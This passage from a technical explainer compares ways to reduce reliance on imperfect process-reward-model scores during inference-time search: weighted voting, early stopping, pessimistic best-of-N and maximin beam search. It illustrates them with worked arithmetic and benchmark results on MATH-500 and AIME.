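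None of these studies tested whether the shared errors come from a bias toward fluent text. Checking whether models agree could hardly reveal such a bias, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, an error that every model makes consistently leaves no contradiction to find. Combining different kinds of check seems more promising. A calculator and a PRM are unlikely to fail on the same step, and even two PRMs can complement each other, as Qwen's and Skywork's did when they responded differently to unfounded assumptions.

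### Voting, stopping early and pessimistic selection

A search can also reduce the influence of each score. The score-weighted vote over final answers that Snell and colleagues used takes the least compute, because it needs no extra calls to the verifier. If every terse correct solution scores 0.78 and every fluent wrong one scores 0.90, best-of-N returns the wrong answer however many correct solutions there are, but a weighted vote returns the right answer if it appears more than about 1.15 times as often as the wrong one.

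Like a plain majority vote, it therefore helps on problems that the generator usually gets right and can hurt on problems where correct solutions are rare. It selects the terse solution's answer only if enough other solutions reach it.

Joo and Klabjan tested a softer form of voting that raises each solution's score by a tenth of its average similarity to the others. This small bonus for agreement made little difference on GSM8K and MATH-500, where accuracy was between 1.2 points lower and 0.7 points higher than with best-of-N.

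Stopping early reduces over-optimisation and saves compute. Best-of-N can make any solution at most N times as likely as in a single attempt. In the earlier example of a rare wrong solution that outscores everything else, stopping at 10 samples instead of 1,000 cuts the chance of returning it from 63% to 1%. But stopping early also limits the chance of finding a right solution. If 2% of solutions are right, even a perfect verifier can't return one more than 20% of the time with 10 samples. Finding the best stopping point also requires problems with known answers.

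Pessimistic best-of-N limits this factor without limiting the number of samples. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) draw a solution at random from those that score above a threshold, with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. They prove that, unlike ordinary best-of-N, which takes the highest-scoring solution, this method does not get worse as N grows.

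With a threshold of 0.70, the terse pen solution scores 0.08 above the threshold and the fluent one 0.20 above. If the generator writes both equally often, the search returns the terse solution 29% of the time, which is more than best-of-N, which never returns it, but less than the 50% from choosing at random. Pessimism limits the damage from a wrong ranking but doesn't correct the ranking. Its main drawback is that setting the threshold well takes extra samples. It also discards any solution that scores below the threshold.

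### Keeping dissimilar paths

These methods all choose among complete solutions, so they can't recover a path that beam search has already deleted. Yu and colleagues' random draws kept more valid paths, probably because they kept more varied ones. Joo and Klabjan aim for variety directly with maximin search. They assume that a PRM makes similar errors on similar paths, and they pick the set of paths whose total score would be highest if those errors were as bad as possible.

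For each possible set of paths to keep, the method calculates

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities)

where B reflects how unreliable the scores are. The second sum runs over every ordered pair of paths in the set, including each path paired with itself. The similarity of two paths is 1 if the PRM represents them identically and falls towards 0 as the representations diverge. Two identical paths therefore cost B × √4, or 2B, and two unrelated ones only B × √2, or about 1.41B.

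Suppose the search keeps two paths and has three to choose from: the fluent first step for the pens at 0.95, a rewording of it at 0.94 and the terse step at 0.80. Ordinary beam search keeps the two fluent steps. If B is 0.3 and the terse step is unrelated to the others, maximin search scores that pair at 1.89 − 0.60 = 1.29. It scores the first fluent step and the terse one at 1.75 − 0.42 = 1.33, so it keeps those two instead.

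In this example, the terse step survives only if it scores above about 0.76, because below that the gain from variety no longer makes up for the lower score. The method also uses the PRM's own representations to tell whether two paths differ, so it doesn't protect a terse step that the PRM represents as nearly the same as the fluent one.

Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small generators and Skywork's 1.5B PRM. The budget N is the number of paths the search extends in parallel. Both kinds of beam search keep a quarter of these paths at each step. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent.

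| Generator | N | Best-of-N | Ordinary beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Maximin search gained 0.6 to 4.4 points over ordinary beam search and beat best-of-N in every row. Across all 16 combinations of four problem sets, two generators and two budgets, it came first alone in 10, tied for first in four and lost in two. All four ties were on AIME sets, which have only 30 questions each.

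They summarise the average gain over beam search as 17% to 35%, but their detailed results give averages of about 3% to 28%. Even these averages depend heavily on AIME, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% improvement. The percentage-point gains on MATH-500 are a better guide, and they are modest. However, the method needs no training and added only 0.27% to the running time with 16 paths.

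In another test, they added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. With a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. If the original scores lay between 0 and 1, as this PRM's usually do, noise of that size would have hidden most of the information in them. The small losses suggest that much of the accuracy of both searches came from the generator, and that part of maximin's advantage came from variety.

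However, the noise was independent for each score, whereas the method is mainly meant to guard against errors that similar paths share. A closer test would raise the score of every fluent path by the same amount and count how many terse valid paths survive. A terse path that survives can still lose if the same PRM makes the final choice by score alone.
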